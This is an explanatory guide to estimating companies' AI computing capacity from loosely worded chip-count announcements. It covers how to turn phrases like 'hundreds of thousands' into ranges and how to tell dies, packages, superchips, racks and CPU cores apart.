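# Estimating AI computing capacity from announced chip counts

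## Chips, cores, vCPUs and fleets: the terms and the steps

AI computing capacity is the amount of hardware a company can use to train and run AI models. Companies seldom publish it, but they do announce deals, often giving only round quantities of hardware, such as "hundreds of thousands" of one item or "tens of millions" of another. To estimate capacity from these figures, someone has to work out which product each refers to, how many units it could cover, how much computing each unit can do, and how many units will be running on a given date. The resulting estimate is a range, which is often wide.

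In November 2025, OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement covers "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), with room to expand to "tens of millions" of CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors found in any computer). OpenAI named two generations of GPU, the GB200 and the GB300, but not how many of each. It set a target of deploying all the capacity before the end of 2026 but published no schedule. "Hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 GPUs or 900,000. The CPU figure is even vaguer, because people use "CPU" for a whole processor, for one of the cores inside it, or for the unit in which clouds rent out processing. A modern processor can have more than a hundred cores, so estimates can differ a hundredfold depending on which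 meaning is used.

In April 2026 Amazon announced that Meta would deploy "tens of millions of Graviton cores". Graviton is the family of CPUs that AWS designs for its own data centers. Amazon singled out the newest model, Graviton5, as suited to the work, but did not disclose what share of the cores would be Graviton5, how many tens of millions there would be, when they would run, or who would own them. SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026) described Meta as buying access, which means that it rents the cores. According to the same article, Graviton5 has 192 cores, so ten million cores would come to only about 52,000 processors, and reading "cores" as "chips" would overstate the number of chips almost two-hundredfold.

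### Who uses the estimates

Forecasters of AI progress need to know how much computing capacity exists, because developers have improved their models largely by using more of it. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak computing rate of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if the trend held. To test that projection, a forecaster needs to know whether any single developer will have that much hardware running by then, and announcements are often the only evidence.

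Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's 90% interval, the range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for Google DeepMind. These ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have had more computing capacity than OpenAI.

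Epoch AI also lists policymakers among its intended readers. Officials who set a compute threshold that triggers extra legal duties for developers need to know roughly which companies would cross it. Officials who limit exports of AI chips need to know how many chips the buyers already have and how many they can rent abroad. In both cases, the company using a chip may not own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of the computing power they use, so a list of owners would barely show them.

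### Accelerators, CPUs and AI agents

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators. A CPU runs ordinary software. Many CPUs in AI data centers are host CPUs, which sit in the same server as the accelerators, feed them data and run the supporting programs. For years, host CPUs were a minor item that few people outside the industry counted. *The Great Rebalance*, by the market research firm TrendForce, puts the usual ratio in AI data centers at one CPU for every four to eight GPUs.

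AI agents made CPU counts news in 2026. An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in steps, using tools to run code, search the web or look things up in a database. The model runs on accelerators, but most of the tools run on CPUs. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. The CPU's share of the time depended heavily on the task. For an agent that answered questions from a large collection of documents, searching the documents took 81–89% of the total time, while for one that solved math problems with an online calculator, the model took 77–88%. A coding agent spent 25–38% of its time running code on the machine with the weaker GPU and up to 65% on the machine with the stronger one. This may be because a faster GPU shortens the model's part of the job but not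 the CPU's. However, the two machines also had different CPUs, which could account for some of the difference. Several of the researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

A task can spend a large share of its time on the CPU without needing many cores. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, recorded a model's responses on 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on a desktop processor with different numbers of cores. Going from one core to four made the median task only 3–5% faster, and going from four to eight made almost no difference. On tasks like these, each agent can get by with very few cores, and a company needs tens of millions because it runs a great many agents at once. But Adiletta and colleagues also cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a question-answering workload ran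 13 times faster on eight cores than on two.

The boldest estimates come from companies that sell CPUs. Arm designs the cores in Graviton and launched its own processor in March 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026), Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said that a one-gigawatt AI data center has about 30 million CPU cores today and will need at least 120 million once agents are common. The Next Platform estimates that such a site has 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators, which works out to 50–60 cores per accelerator now and 200–240 in Haas's forecast. Arm's new CPU draws about 2.2 watts per core, so the extra 90 million cores would use some 200 megawatts, a fifth of the site's power. Either the accelerators would have to use less power or the site would need more. Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying*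 reported a similar forecast in April from Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, who said that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs had already moved from 1:8 to 1:4 and could reach 1:1.

Prices are better evidence than sellers' forecasts. Tom's Hardware reported that server CPUs had gone up by 10–20% since March and that buyers were waiting about six months for delivery, although limits on Intel's own manufacturing explain part of the shortage. By July, according to AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026), Chinese customers were signing longer-term purchase commitments as prices surged. At least one company already runs a cluster with far more cores per GPU than Haas foresees. Huang and colleagues, in *SwarmX* (2026), describe a production cluster for agents with several million CPU cores and nearly a thousand GPUs, which is thousands of cores for each GPU.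 (Adiletta and colleagues put the same cluster at nearly one million cores. Even published counts need checking.)

CPU fleets are also harder to estimate than accelerator fleets because CPUs have many uses outside AI. An accelerator of this class has few, so its maker's sales are a good guide to AI capacity. TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* reports that TSMC, the manufacturer of most advanced chips, leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue because it cannot tell whether a given CPU will end up in a PC or an AI data center.

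### From die to fleet

Computing hardware comes in nested levels, and an announced count can refer to any of them. A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the finished part that a company sells as a chip, and it may hold several dies. Servers hold packages, racks hold servers, and a data center holds from a few racks to thousands. A fleet is all the chips that one company owns or uses, across all its sites.

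The table follows one accelerator product and one CPU product up through these levels. NVIDIA lists the contents of its GB200 NVL72 rack and, on its developer site, describes the servers inside it. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* reports that each Blackwell GPU consists of two dies. For the CPU, Mohamed Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* describes Arm's air-cooled reference design. The data center row uses the figures from Haas and The Next Platform.

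| Level | Accelerators (Nvidia GB200 NVL72) | CPUs (Arm AGI CPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Half of one GPU | Half of one CPU, 68 cores |
| Package | 1 GPU | 1 CPU, 136 cores |
| Server | 4 GPUs and 2 host CPUs | 2 CPUs, 272 cores |
| Rack | 18 servers: 72 GPUs and 36 host CPUs | 30 servers: 60 CPUs, 8,160 cores |
| Data center of 1 gigawatt | 500,000–600,000 accelerators of all makes | 30 million cores of all makes today |
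| Fleet | All accelerators that one company owns or uses | All CPUs that one company owns or uses |

Product names do not always match a level. Strictly, a "GB200" is one host CPU joined to two GPUs, which Nvidia calls a superchip. It falls between the package and server levels, but people also use the name for a single GPU.

A core is an independent processing unit inside a CPU. Some cores can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Cloud providers usually rent out instance types rather than whole processors. An instance type is a named bundle with a fixed amount of memory and processing, and the processing is stated in vCPUs (virtual CPUs). On many instance types, a vCPU is one thread. AWS's *CPU options for Amazon EC2 instances* gives the example of the m5.xlarge, which has two cores with two threads each, and therefore four vCPUs. On other instance types, a vCPU is a whole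 core. AWS re:Post's *What is a vCPU on a C7a instance* explains that this is the case for Graviton because its cores run only one thread each. A million vCPUs can therefore mean a million cores or half a million, depending on the instance type. A SKU (stock-keeping unit) is a specific product as sold, whether a chip model or an instance type.

Companies often describe a data center by its electrical power, which can be measured at several levels. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses, and the ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At those ratios, a site with one gigawatt of total power has between 0.71 and 0.83 gigawatts for computing equipment. The GPUs get only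 part of that, because host CPUs, memory and network equipment also draw power. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a facility draws 2.44 watts at peak for every watt that goes to a GPU.

Anyone estimating a company's fleet has to choose between counting the chips it owns and counting the chips it uses. Meta rents Graviton processors from Amazon, so a total that counts Amazon's fleet by ownership and Meta's by use includes those processors twice. The two counts can also differ within one company. Google's AI laboratory cannot use all of Google's computing power, because the company rents out a large part of it or assigns it to other work (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

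### The chain of conversion

A single formula leads from the announced phrase to the capacity in operation:

**capacity running at date *t* = announced units × counting correction × cores (or H100e) per unit × share running at *t***

Each factor has its own step, with its own evidence and its own typical mistakes.

- **Announced units.** The estimator turns the wording into a range of counts and leaves out any option to expand that the customer has not yet taken up. Where a company has announced no count at all, an estimate from sales and spending, or from the power of its buildings, takes the place of this factor.
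- **Counting correction.** This factor converts whatever the announcer counted into packages. It is 1 if the announcer counted packages, ½ for the dies of a Blackwell GPU, 2 for GB200 superchips and 72 for GB200 NVL72 racks.
- **Cores or H100e per unit.** For CPUs this is the number of cores in the product, such as 192 for Graviton5. For accelerators it is the chip's peak rate divided by that of an H100. If the announcement is already in cores, this factor and the counting correction are both 1. If it is in vCPUs, the estimator multiplies by 1 or by ½ to get cores.
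- **Share running at *t*.** Chips take time to deliver, install and switch on. The share lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the date. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its deployment.

Suppose a company announces one million of Google's TPUv7 chips and 40% are running at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates a TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100e, so the running capacity is 1,000,000 × 1 × 2.3 × 0.4 = 920,000 H100e. For 100,000 Graviton5 processors with half running, the formula gives 100,000 × 1 × 192 × 0.5 = 9.6 million cores. The two results can't be combined, because H100e measures only the arithmetic of accelerators and the core count covers only CPUs. Both describe what the hardware could do at its peak, and actual work falls short of that.

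Most of the factors are ranges, and their errors multiply. If the count could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the capacity per unit by a factor of 1.5, the highest possible answer is nine times the lowest. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the last step is to combine the ranges by probability, which gives a narrower interval. Epoch AI does this for developers' fleets by drawing many random values for each uncertain quantity and keeping the middle 90% of the results. In most of its intervals for chip sales, the top is still about twice the bottom, even though the evidence is better than for most announcements.

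## Turning the wording of an announcement into a range

The first factor in the chain, the number of announced units, usually comes from a sentence or two in a press release. The parts that matter are the number phrase, the unit, the verb and the date. It helps to record these separately for each claim, because one release can make several claims about different hardware. The first three rows below come from the OpenAI release of November 2025, and the last comes from Amazon's release about Meta.

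| Claim | Number phrase | Unit | Verb | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main purchase | "hundreds of thousands" | Nvidia GPUs | "is accessing" | "before the end of 2026", as a target |
| OpenAI's room to grow | "tens of millions" | CPUs | "ability to expand to" | None |
| AWS's existing clusters | "topping 500K" | Chips | "running" | November 2025 |
| Meta's agreement | "tens of millions" | Graviton cores | "signed an agreement to deploy" | None |

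The wording should come from the companies' own text, because news reports change units and drop qualifiers. Even a company's own summary can change the unit. OpenAI wrote of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in the body of its release, but of "hundreds of thousands of chips" in the bullet points at the top. If host CPUs are included, the chip count for a GB200 system would be 50% higher than its GPU count. A reporter working from the bullet points could not tell which count was meant.

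### The number phrase

Read strictly, "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 999,999, because the plural requires at least two hundred thousand and a writer would use a different word for a million or more. WordCounter's *Tens of Thousands* (2016) uses the same argument to get 20,000 to 99,999 for "tens of thousands". The upper limit is only a convention. A crowd of 200,000 contains tens of thousands of people, but as Book of Bad Arguments points out, describing it that way badly understates its size. Companies announcing a deal seldom want to understate it, so the upper limit is fairly safe. The lower limit is less reliable. A company with 150,000 GPUs might call them "hundreds of thousands", so the loose reading starts at 100,000.

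The estimator has to decide how to spread probability within those limits. A flat distribution makes 400,000–800,000 twice as likely as 200,000–400,000 and puts the median at 600,000. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so each of those two ranges gets 43%. That suits a phrase that conveys little more than an order of magnitude and a chain of conversions in which errors multiply. Epoch AI similarly takes the geometric mean of its low and high estimates for chip prices, so $10,000 and $15,000 give about $12,200. Nobody has shown that the sizes of chip deals follow a log-uniform distribution, and the estimator should drop it when better evidence is available.

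For a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, two formulas are enough:

**value at probability *p* = *a* × (*b*/*a*)^*p***

**mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)**

For the strict reading, *a* is 200,000, *b* is practically 1,000,000 and their ratio is 5:

- Median: 200,000 × 5^0.5 ≈ 447,000
- Mean: 800,000 / ln 5 ≈ 497,000
- Bottom of the 90% interval: 200,000 × 5^0.05 ≈ 217,000
- Top of the 90% interval: 200,000 × 5^0.95 ≈ 923,000

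The loose reading lowers the median to 316,000 and puts 30% of the probability below 200,000. For "tens of millions", all the strict figures are a hundred times larger, with a median of 44.7 million.

### Why the low end is more likely

A company with 900,000 GPUs would probably write "nearly a million", which is just as short and more impressive, so "hundreds of thousands" is some evidence for a lower number. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, use a formal version of this reasoning to model how people understand "more than". In their model, the listener starts with a probability for each possible quantity, multiplies it by the chance that a speaker with that quantity would choose those words, and rescales the results to add up to one.

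The same calculation works for "hundreds of thousands". Suppose a company with 200,000 to 500,000 GPUs would always use the phrase. A company with 500,000 to 800,000 would use it half the time, because it could also say "more than half a million", and one with over 800,000 would use it only one time in five. Applied to the strict log-uniform distribution, these weights give a median of about 364,000, a mean of 410,000 and a 90% interval of 212,000 to 776,000. They lower the top of the interval by almost 150,000 and hardly change the bottom. The weights are guesses, so an estimator should try others to see how much the answer depends on them.

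The wording of OpenAI's release is weak evidence for the low end of the range. The same paragraph uses "hundreds of thousands" for OpenAI's GPUs and "topping 500K" for AWS's existing clusters. If the deal clearly covered more than 500,000 GPUs, the release could have used similar wording for both. But the two companies may not have settled the final number, or may have agreed to keep it vague, so the wording makes high numbers less likely without ruling them out.

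### Experiments on "more than" and "over"

Linguists have tested whether readers reason this way about numbers. *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* (Cummins, Sauerland and Solt, 2012) reports an experiment in which 1,200 people read a one-line newspaper report about attendance at a public meeting and estimated how many had come, some with a range and others with a single number. The median top of the range was 149 for "more than 100", 127.5 for "more than 110" and 100 for "more than 93". Most people apparently stopped near the next round number that the newspaper could have used. One participant explained that if attendance had been higher, "the paper would have said more than 200".

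Cummins and colleagues concluded that people infer a wider range above rounder numbers. Hesse and Benz (2020), in *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals*, tested 1,270 American adults on a wider set of numbers and found that the size of the number mattered but its roundness made little difference. As Carcassi and Szymanik describe the results, the median guess was about 10 above the stated number for numbers around 100, 100 above for thousands and 1,000 above for tens of thousands. People's guesses still tended to stop at the next landmark number, which for the largest numbers was a multiple of 5,000.

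The two teams disagree about the cause, but both found that people took "more than *N*" to mean a little above *N*. If the pattern Hesse and Benz found held for larger numbers, readers would put "more than 500,000" at about 510,000, with an upper limit of 550,000. This is an extrapolation, because the largest number Hesse and Benz used was 25,000. A safer upper limit is one and a half times the stated number, in line with the limit of 149 that Cummins and colleagues found for "more than 100".

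Sometimes a writer has a special reason to mention a particular number. In a second experiment, Cummins and colleagues gave 45 people short dialogues, in some of which the number had already come up, for instance as a sales target. People's estimates were further from the number when it had already come up, although the difference was not statistically significant for "more than" on its own. A company that had promised a million chips might well report "more than a million" whatever the exact total, so the upper limit should be higher.

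Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) provide the best data on "over" and several other qualifiers in *Natural language of uncertainty*. They asked online workers for the smallest and largest values that a phrase could mean, and collected 6,038 ranges for 16 wordings, including a number with no qualifier. "Over" and "above" gave similar results. They also fitted a formula that predicts the width of the range from the number's size and roundness. For "over one million" it gives a width of about 87,000, but individual answers commonly differed from the prediction by a factor of four or more.

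None of these researchers tested the phrase "well over". A writer who adds "well" presumably has a number clearly above the one stated, but too low to support a more impressive figure. For "well over 500,000", a range of 550,000 to one million is reasonable.

### "Nearly", "up to" and numbers with no qualifier

The formula of Ferson and colleagues gives "nearly one million" a width of about 99,000, which suggests a range of 900,000 to one million. Some of their participants thought "nearly" allowed values above the number as well as below it. In a company announcement, a count above one million is unlikely, because a company that had passed a million would want to say so.

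"Up to" is the qualifier whose omission from a news report misleads most. "Up to a million chips" is compatible with 200,000, because the phrase sets no lower limit. The estimator has to get one from other evidence, such as the amount of money committed. The upper limit isn't firm either. *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers*, by McNabb, Alexandropoulou and colleagues, reports experiments in English and Greek which found that a speaker can cancel the limit in "up to" but not the one in "at most". A company can therefore announce "up to a million chips, and perhaps more" without contradicting itself.

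People tend to take a number with no qualifier as exact. In Ferson and colleagues' data, 94% of the ranges for bare numbers had equal lower and upper bounds. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, compared round numbers such as 40 with nearby numbers such as 42. When asked directly, participants were more willing to accept a slightly wrong figure if it was round. But when they only had to say what a speaker meant, they took both kinds of number as exact.

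Solt, Cummins and Palmovic note in *The Preference for Approximation* that speakers often round even when they know the precise value. Commercial writers round too. Katzir and Ariel cite a study in which the piece counts printed on jigsaw puzzle boxes were usually round and often somewhat inaccurate.

Nvidia's figures show how far an announced number might be from the true one. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives about 4.3 million chips and about $126 billion in revenue. Both results fit Huang's figures if he rounded to one significant digit. On that assumption, "4 million" covers 3.5 to 4.5 million. "One million" covers 950,000 to 1.5 million, which is a wider range relative to its size and a lopsided one. This is because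 940,000 rounds to 900,000, while 1.4 million rounds to one million.

Some announcements give no number. Amazon, for example, opened its release by saying that Meta would deploy Graviton processors "at scale". This wording should not be turned into a range, because the meaning of such phrases depends almost entirely on context. *What makes a few more than a lot* (Pogue, 2013) reports a survey in which "a few" Facebook friends could mean 76 people, while four houses could count as "a lot".

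### How far the experiments apply to companies

Participants in these experiments had good reason to trust the speaker. Cummins and colleagues told people in their second experiment to assume that the speaker was well informed, truthful and cooperative. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from earlier work that the precision of a statement no longer affects readers' judgment when they doubt the speaker's cooperation or expertise. A company writing a press release is well informed and has reasons to avoid outright falsehoods, but is only partly cooperative, because it wants to impress investors and may not want competitors to know its exact capacity.

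A second limitation is that the researchers measured what readers inferred, but the estimator needs to know what writers had in mind. Nobody seems to have compared a large set of corporate phrases with the true counts. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an adjustment than for its size. They support putting most of the probability just above *N* for "more than *N*", but not using a range as narrow as the participants gave.

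### The verb and the date

The verb shows how much of the hardware already exists and how firmly the speaker is committed to the rest. From the strongest commitment to the weakest, the common ones are:

1. "Running" means that the hardware is switched on and working. In OpenAI's release, AWS has experience "running" AI infrastructure, with clusters "topping 500K chips". That figure describes individual clusters and not AWS's whole fleet.
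2. "Deployed" means installed and ready for use, provided that it is in the past tense. OpenAI's capacity was only "targeted to be deployed" by the end of 2026, which makes it a plan.
3. "Landed" suggests that chips have reached the buyer, but some may still be waiting for racks or power. Amazon has used the word in "1.4 million chips landed".
4. "Shipped" means that the chips have left the seller. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, a figure that counts two dies per GPU. Shipment totals are also cumulative, so they can include chips that have since gone out of service.
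5. "Ordered" means that a buyer has made a commitment, but delivery may be late and the buyer may cancel. The long-term purchase commitments that AsiaOne reported from Chinese buyers of server CPUs in 2026 belong here.
6. "Will have access to" is a promise of future use, perhaps in stages. OpenAI's bullet points have this form: AWS is "to provide" servers with hundreds of thousands of chips. A contract with a price, such as OpenAI's $38 billion commitment, can make such a promise about as firm as an order.
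7. "Ability to expand to" commits the customer to nothing. OpenAI's "tens of millions of CPUs" are of this kind, so the figure belongs in a high scenario and not in the central estimate.

The present tense in an announcement can mislead readers about how much hardware is already installed. OpenAI wrote that it "is accessing" hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but in the next paragraph it set the end of 2026 as the target for deploying all the capacity, so "is accessing" covers hardware that AWS had yet to install. Amazon wrote that Meta's deployment "starts with" tens of millions of cores, which could be the size of the first delivery or of the whole initial contract.

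Each date should stay with the claim it belongs to. OpenAI's release gives at least three: use starts immediately, the initial capacity should be in place before the end of 2026, and the agreement will grow over seven years. Spreading the GPUs evenly over seven years would put only about a sixth of them in operation at the end of 2026, but OpenAI's target was to have all of them running by then. Amazon gave no date for Meta's cores, so the wording doesn't support a forecast for any particular month.

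The table gives a starting range for each kind of phrase. The limits for "more than" and "well over" are the most debatable.

| Phrase | Starting range | Where to put the weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundreds of thousands", strict | 200,000–999,999 | Log-uniform (median 447,000), or tilted toward the low end (about 364,000) |
| "Hundreds of thousands", loose | 100,000–999,999 | Log-uniform (median 316,000) |
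| "Tens of millions", strict | 20–99.9 million | Log-uniform (median 44.7 million), or tilted toward the low end |
| "More than", "over" or "topping" 500,000 | 500,000–750,000 | Mostly near the bottom |
| "Well over 500,000" | 550,000–1 million | Toward the bottom |
| "Nearly a million" | 900,000–1 million | Evenly |
| "Up to a million" | 0–1 million | Depends on a lower limit from other evidence |
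| "4 million", no qualifier | 3.5–4.5 million | Mostly near 4 million |
| "One million", no qualifier | 950,000–1.5 million | Mostly near 1 million |
| "Ability to expand to tens of millions" | 0 in the central estimate | 20–99.9 million in a high scenario only |
| "At scale" | None | Use spending or power instead |

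## What counts as one chip

The counting correction converts announced units into packages. Leaving it out can double or halve an estimate, because people use "chip" and even "GPU" for several different things. The table counts the processors in one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, excluding networking chips.

| Unit | Number in one rack |
|---|---|
| Servers | 18 |
| Superchips | 36 |
| Host CPUs | 36 |
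| GPUs, counted as packages | 72 |
| GPUs and CPUs together | 108 |
| GPU dies | 144 |

Someone who writes about the "chips" in such a rack could mean 36, 72, 108 or 144 of them.

### Six million Blackwells or three million

In a speech on October 28, 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, the GPU generation after Hopper, in roughly their first four quarters of production. He was counting each die as a GPU. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips by the usual count of one per package. His spoken words were ambiguous. He said each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), which could mean 6 million packages containing 12 million dies. But his slide gave the figure as 6 million GPUs, and Epoch AI quotes its small print as "Blackwell and Rubin are 2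 GPUs per chip". (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.)

Huang also forecast 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026, and compared them with the 4 million Hopper GPUs Nvidia had sold outside China. A Hopper GPU has only one die, so the forecast is five times the Hopper total in dies but only two and a half times in packages. Elsewhere in the speech, Huang said that a Blackwell rack has 72 GPUs, this time counting packages, so an estimator has to check the unit of each figure separately.

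The headline of *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) misreported the forecast as 20 million Blackwell "chips". On the slide, a chip is a package with two GPUs, so the correct number was 10 million, including some Rubins.

### Rack names

The number in a name such as NVL72 is the number of GPUs that Nvidia's NVLink connections join into one system. In March 2025, Jensen Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong" and that NVL144 would have suited the rack better (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*). Nvidia then announced its first Rubin rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it has 72 GPU packages, like the Blackwell rack. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) calls this way of counting the third rule of "Jensen math", after two that doubled the headline figures for computing speed and bandwidth.

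Nvidia dropped the new rule in January 2026 and renamed the rack Vera Rubin NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said the company wanted to be consistent with its naming of Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia was still using the name in July 2026, so it currently counts a package with two dies as one Rubin GPU.

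The old names have since been reused for different hardware. In March 2026, Huang presented a rack called Kyber for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, and said it connects 144 GPUs (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) lists this rack as the NVL144 and describes an NVL576 made of eight racks with 72 GPUs each. A year earlier, NVL576 had meant a single rack of 144 four-die packages.

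| Name | Date of use | Racks | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 to January 2026 | 1 | 72 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | From January 2026 | 1 | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | From March 2026 | 1 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2025 | 1 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | From March 2026 | 8 | 576 |

An order for 1,000 "NVL144" racks could mean 72,000 or 144,000 GPUs. An estimator needs the announcement date and the GPU generation to tell which.

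### Superchips

A GB200 superchip joins one Grace CPU to two Blackwell GPUs. The GB300 has the same layout with a newer version of Blackwell. News reports often call the whole superchip a chip. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025), for example, uses "GB200 and GB300 chips" this way. An announcement of 100,000 GB200s would then cover 200,000 GPUs and 100,000 CPUs, or 300,000 chips in all. If the writer used "GB200" loosely for a single GPU, it covers only 100,000 GPUs.

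A GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, and each GPU contains two dies, so the two counts are easy to confuse. An estimator who has already halved Huang's 6 million to get 3 million packages might halve it again because a GB200 has two GPUs. The result, 1.5 million, would be the number of superchips if every Blackwell GPU were in one. Epoch AI notes that the slide's small print referred to the dies in a package, not to superchips.

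### Chips from other makers

Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines in one package two dies similar to the one in its predecessor, the 910B. The gap between two estimates can therefore depend on whether they are compared in packages or dies. For 2025, Epoch AI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. In packages, the totals are 805,000 and 700,000, a difference of 15%. In dies, they are about 1.46 million and 1.05 million, a difference of 39%. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower estimate, 200,000 Ascends. Confusing dies with packages could explain a factor of two at most, so the gap must have some other cause. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

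Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 also have two main dies each, but both companies count the package as one chip. Morgan Stanley's forecast for Trainium2 supports this reading. Based on TSMC's packaging capacity, the bank expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025. If Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips "landed" counted dies, it would equal only 700,000 packages, well below the forecast for 2025 alone.

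For some chips the factor would be larger than two. AMD's MI300X has eight computing dies, and a standard server holds eight packages. Patel and colleagues joked that AMD could follow Nvidia's example and call such a server a system of 64 GPUs.

### Servers

In July 2026, Nvidia said that it had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers, as reported by Roach (2026), in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers’*. These servers use Grace as their main processor and have no GPUs. Nvidia sells Grace for them in two forms: a single CPU with 72 cores, and the Grace CPU Superchip, which joins two of these CPUs for a total of 144 cores. (Here "superchip" refers to a product with no GPU at all.) On the strict reading of "hundreds of thousands", the limits are:

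- Lowest: 200,000 servers × 1 CPU × 72 cores = 14.4 million cores
- Highest: 999,999 servers × 2 CPUs × 72 cores ≈ 144 million cores

The highest figure would require 2 million CPUs, which is too many. NVIDIA (2026) put total Grace shipments at nearly 2.5 million by the end of May, including the host CPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, mostly in these systems. If 80% of those GPUs were in superchips, they came with 1.2 million Grace CPUs. That leaves at most 1.3 million for standalone servers, or about 94 million cores. The true figure is probably much lower, because Nvidia shipped many more superchips between October and May. This calculation assumes that Nvidia counts a module with two Grace CPUs as two shipments.

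*NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the servers as "just racks with Grace CPUs", but a rack holds many servers. Nvidia's rack for Vera, the successor to Grace, holds 256 CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs*. At that density, 200,000 racks would contain 51 million CPUs, about twenty times the number of Grace CPUs Nvidia had ever shipped.

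An announcement that counts CPUs leaves less room for error. Oracle plans to deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Vera CPUs from 2026 (NVIDIA). Read strictly, that means 200,000 to 1 million CPUs, or 17.6 to 88 million cores at 88 cores each. The top of this range is five times the bottom, compared with ten times for the Grace servers before any correction.

### Tests that expose a wrong unit

When neither the wording nor the small print makes clear what counts as one chip, an estimator can try each possible meaning and see whether the result fits other known figures. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwells is a good example because the correct meaning is known.

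Dividing revenue by the number of packages gives an average price, which can help show whether Nvidia sold 6 million Blackwell packages or 3 million. Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and $111 billion from AI computing products of all generations from February to October. Blackwell revenue over the whole period was therefore below $122 billion, or at most about $20,000 per package for 6 million packages and $41,000 for 3 million. Epoch AI estimates the price at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU in a GB200 system, so only the lower count fits.

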